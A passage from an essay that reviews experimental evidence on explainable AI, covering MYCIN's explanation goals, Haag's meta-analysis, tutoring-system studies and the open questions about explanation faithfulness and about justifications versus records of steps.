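The negative figure is consistent with Haag's small positive one because the comparisons are different. For example, an AI might be right 85% of the time, while people who see its advice are right 78% of the time and people who also see its explanations are right 79%. The explanations help slightly, but both groups would do better to let the AI decide.

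The positive figure is the less certain of the two. It is based on only 24 measurements, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study compared participants who received feedback with participants who did not, so something else about the studies with feedback may explain the difference. Still, the difference suggests a condition on what MYCIN's developers expected, which was that doctors would learn from test cases when to trust the system. The doctors would also have needed to know how those patients turned out.

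Tutoring systems have also produced some direct evidence. In *XAI to Increase the Effectiveness of an Intelligent Pedagogical Agent* (2023), Hostetter, Conati and colleagues compared several versions of a computer tutor, and students learned significantly more from the version that gave personalised explanations. Of all these results, this one best supports the view that an explanation should suit the person asking. *Toward XAI for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2019) found that a student's curiosity and agreeableness made a significant difference to the effects of explanations. Wallis and Shortliffe's scale of expertise from 1 to 10 could not have represented either trait.

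### The early claims that nobody tested

Of the five reasons for MYCIN's explanations, acceptance and persuasion have the most experimental support. The evidence for education and debugging is encouraging but comes from a few systems. Many other claims have hardly any evidence for or against them. Developers still often publish explanation methods without testing them on people, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* reports.

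The biggest gap in the evidence is how an explanation's faithfulness to the system's reasoning affects users. MYCIN's designers insisted on faithfulness and Wick and Thompson relaxed it, but neither team compared the effects. Haag could not determine them either, because most of the experiments did not report how valid their explanations were. *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), a study of 136 people, shows that incorrect explanations affect how much people rely on an AI and how well they perform with it. It does not resolve the harder case, in which a medically correct explanation conceals a faulty rule.

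It is also unclear whether a justification leads to better decisions than a record of steps. Ye and Johnson's auditors found justifications more convincing, but Clancey wanted doctors to know the reason for the tetracycline rule so that they could tell when to break it. A fair test would include patients for whom the rule gives the wrong answer. Haag's meta-analysis does not answer this question, because its three types of explanation all describe what influenced a model's output and none gives a reason for it in Swartout's sense.

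Van Lent and colleagues could have run a fairly simple test of whether their explanations stopped captains from wrongly blaming the AI. For example, they could have shown captains some missions that failed because of bad orders and others that failed because of faults deliberately added to the soldiers' program, then asked what went wrong in each. If the explanations only made captains trust the soldiers more, their answers would have been better for the missions with bad orders and worse for those with program faults.
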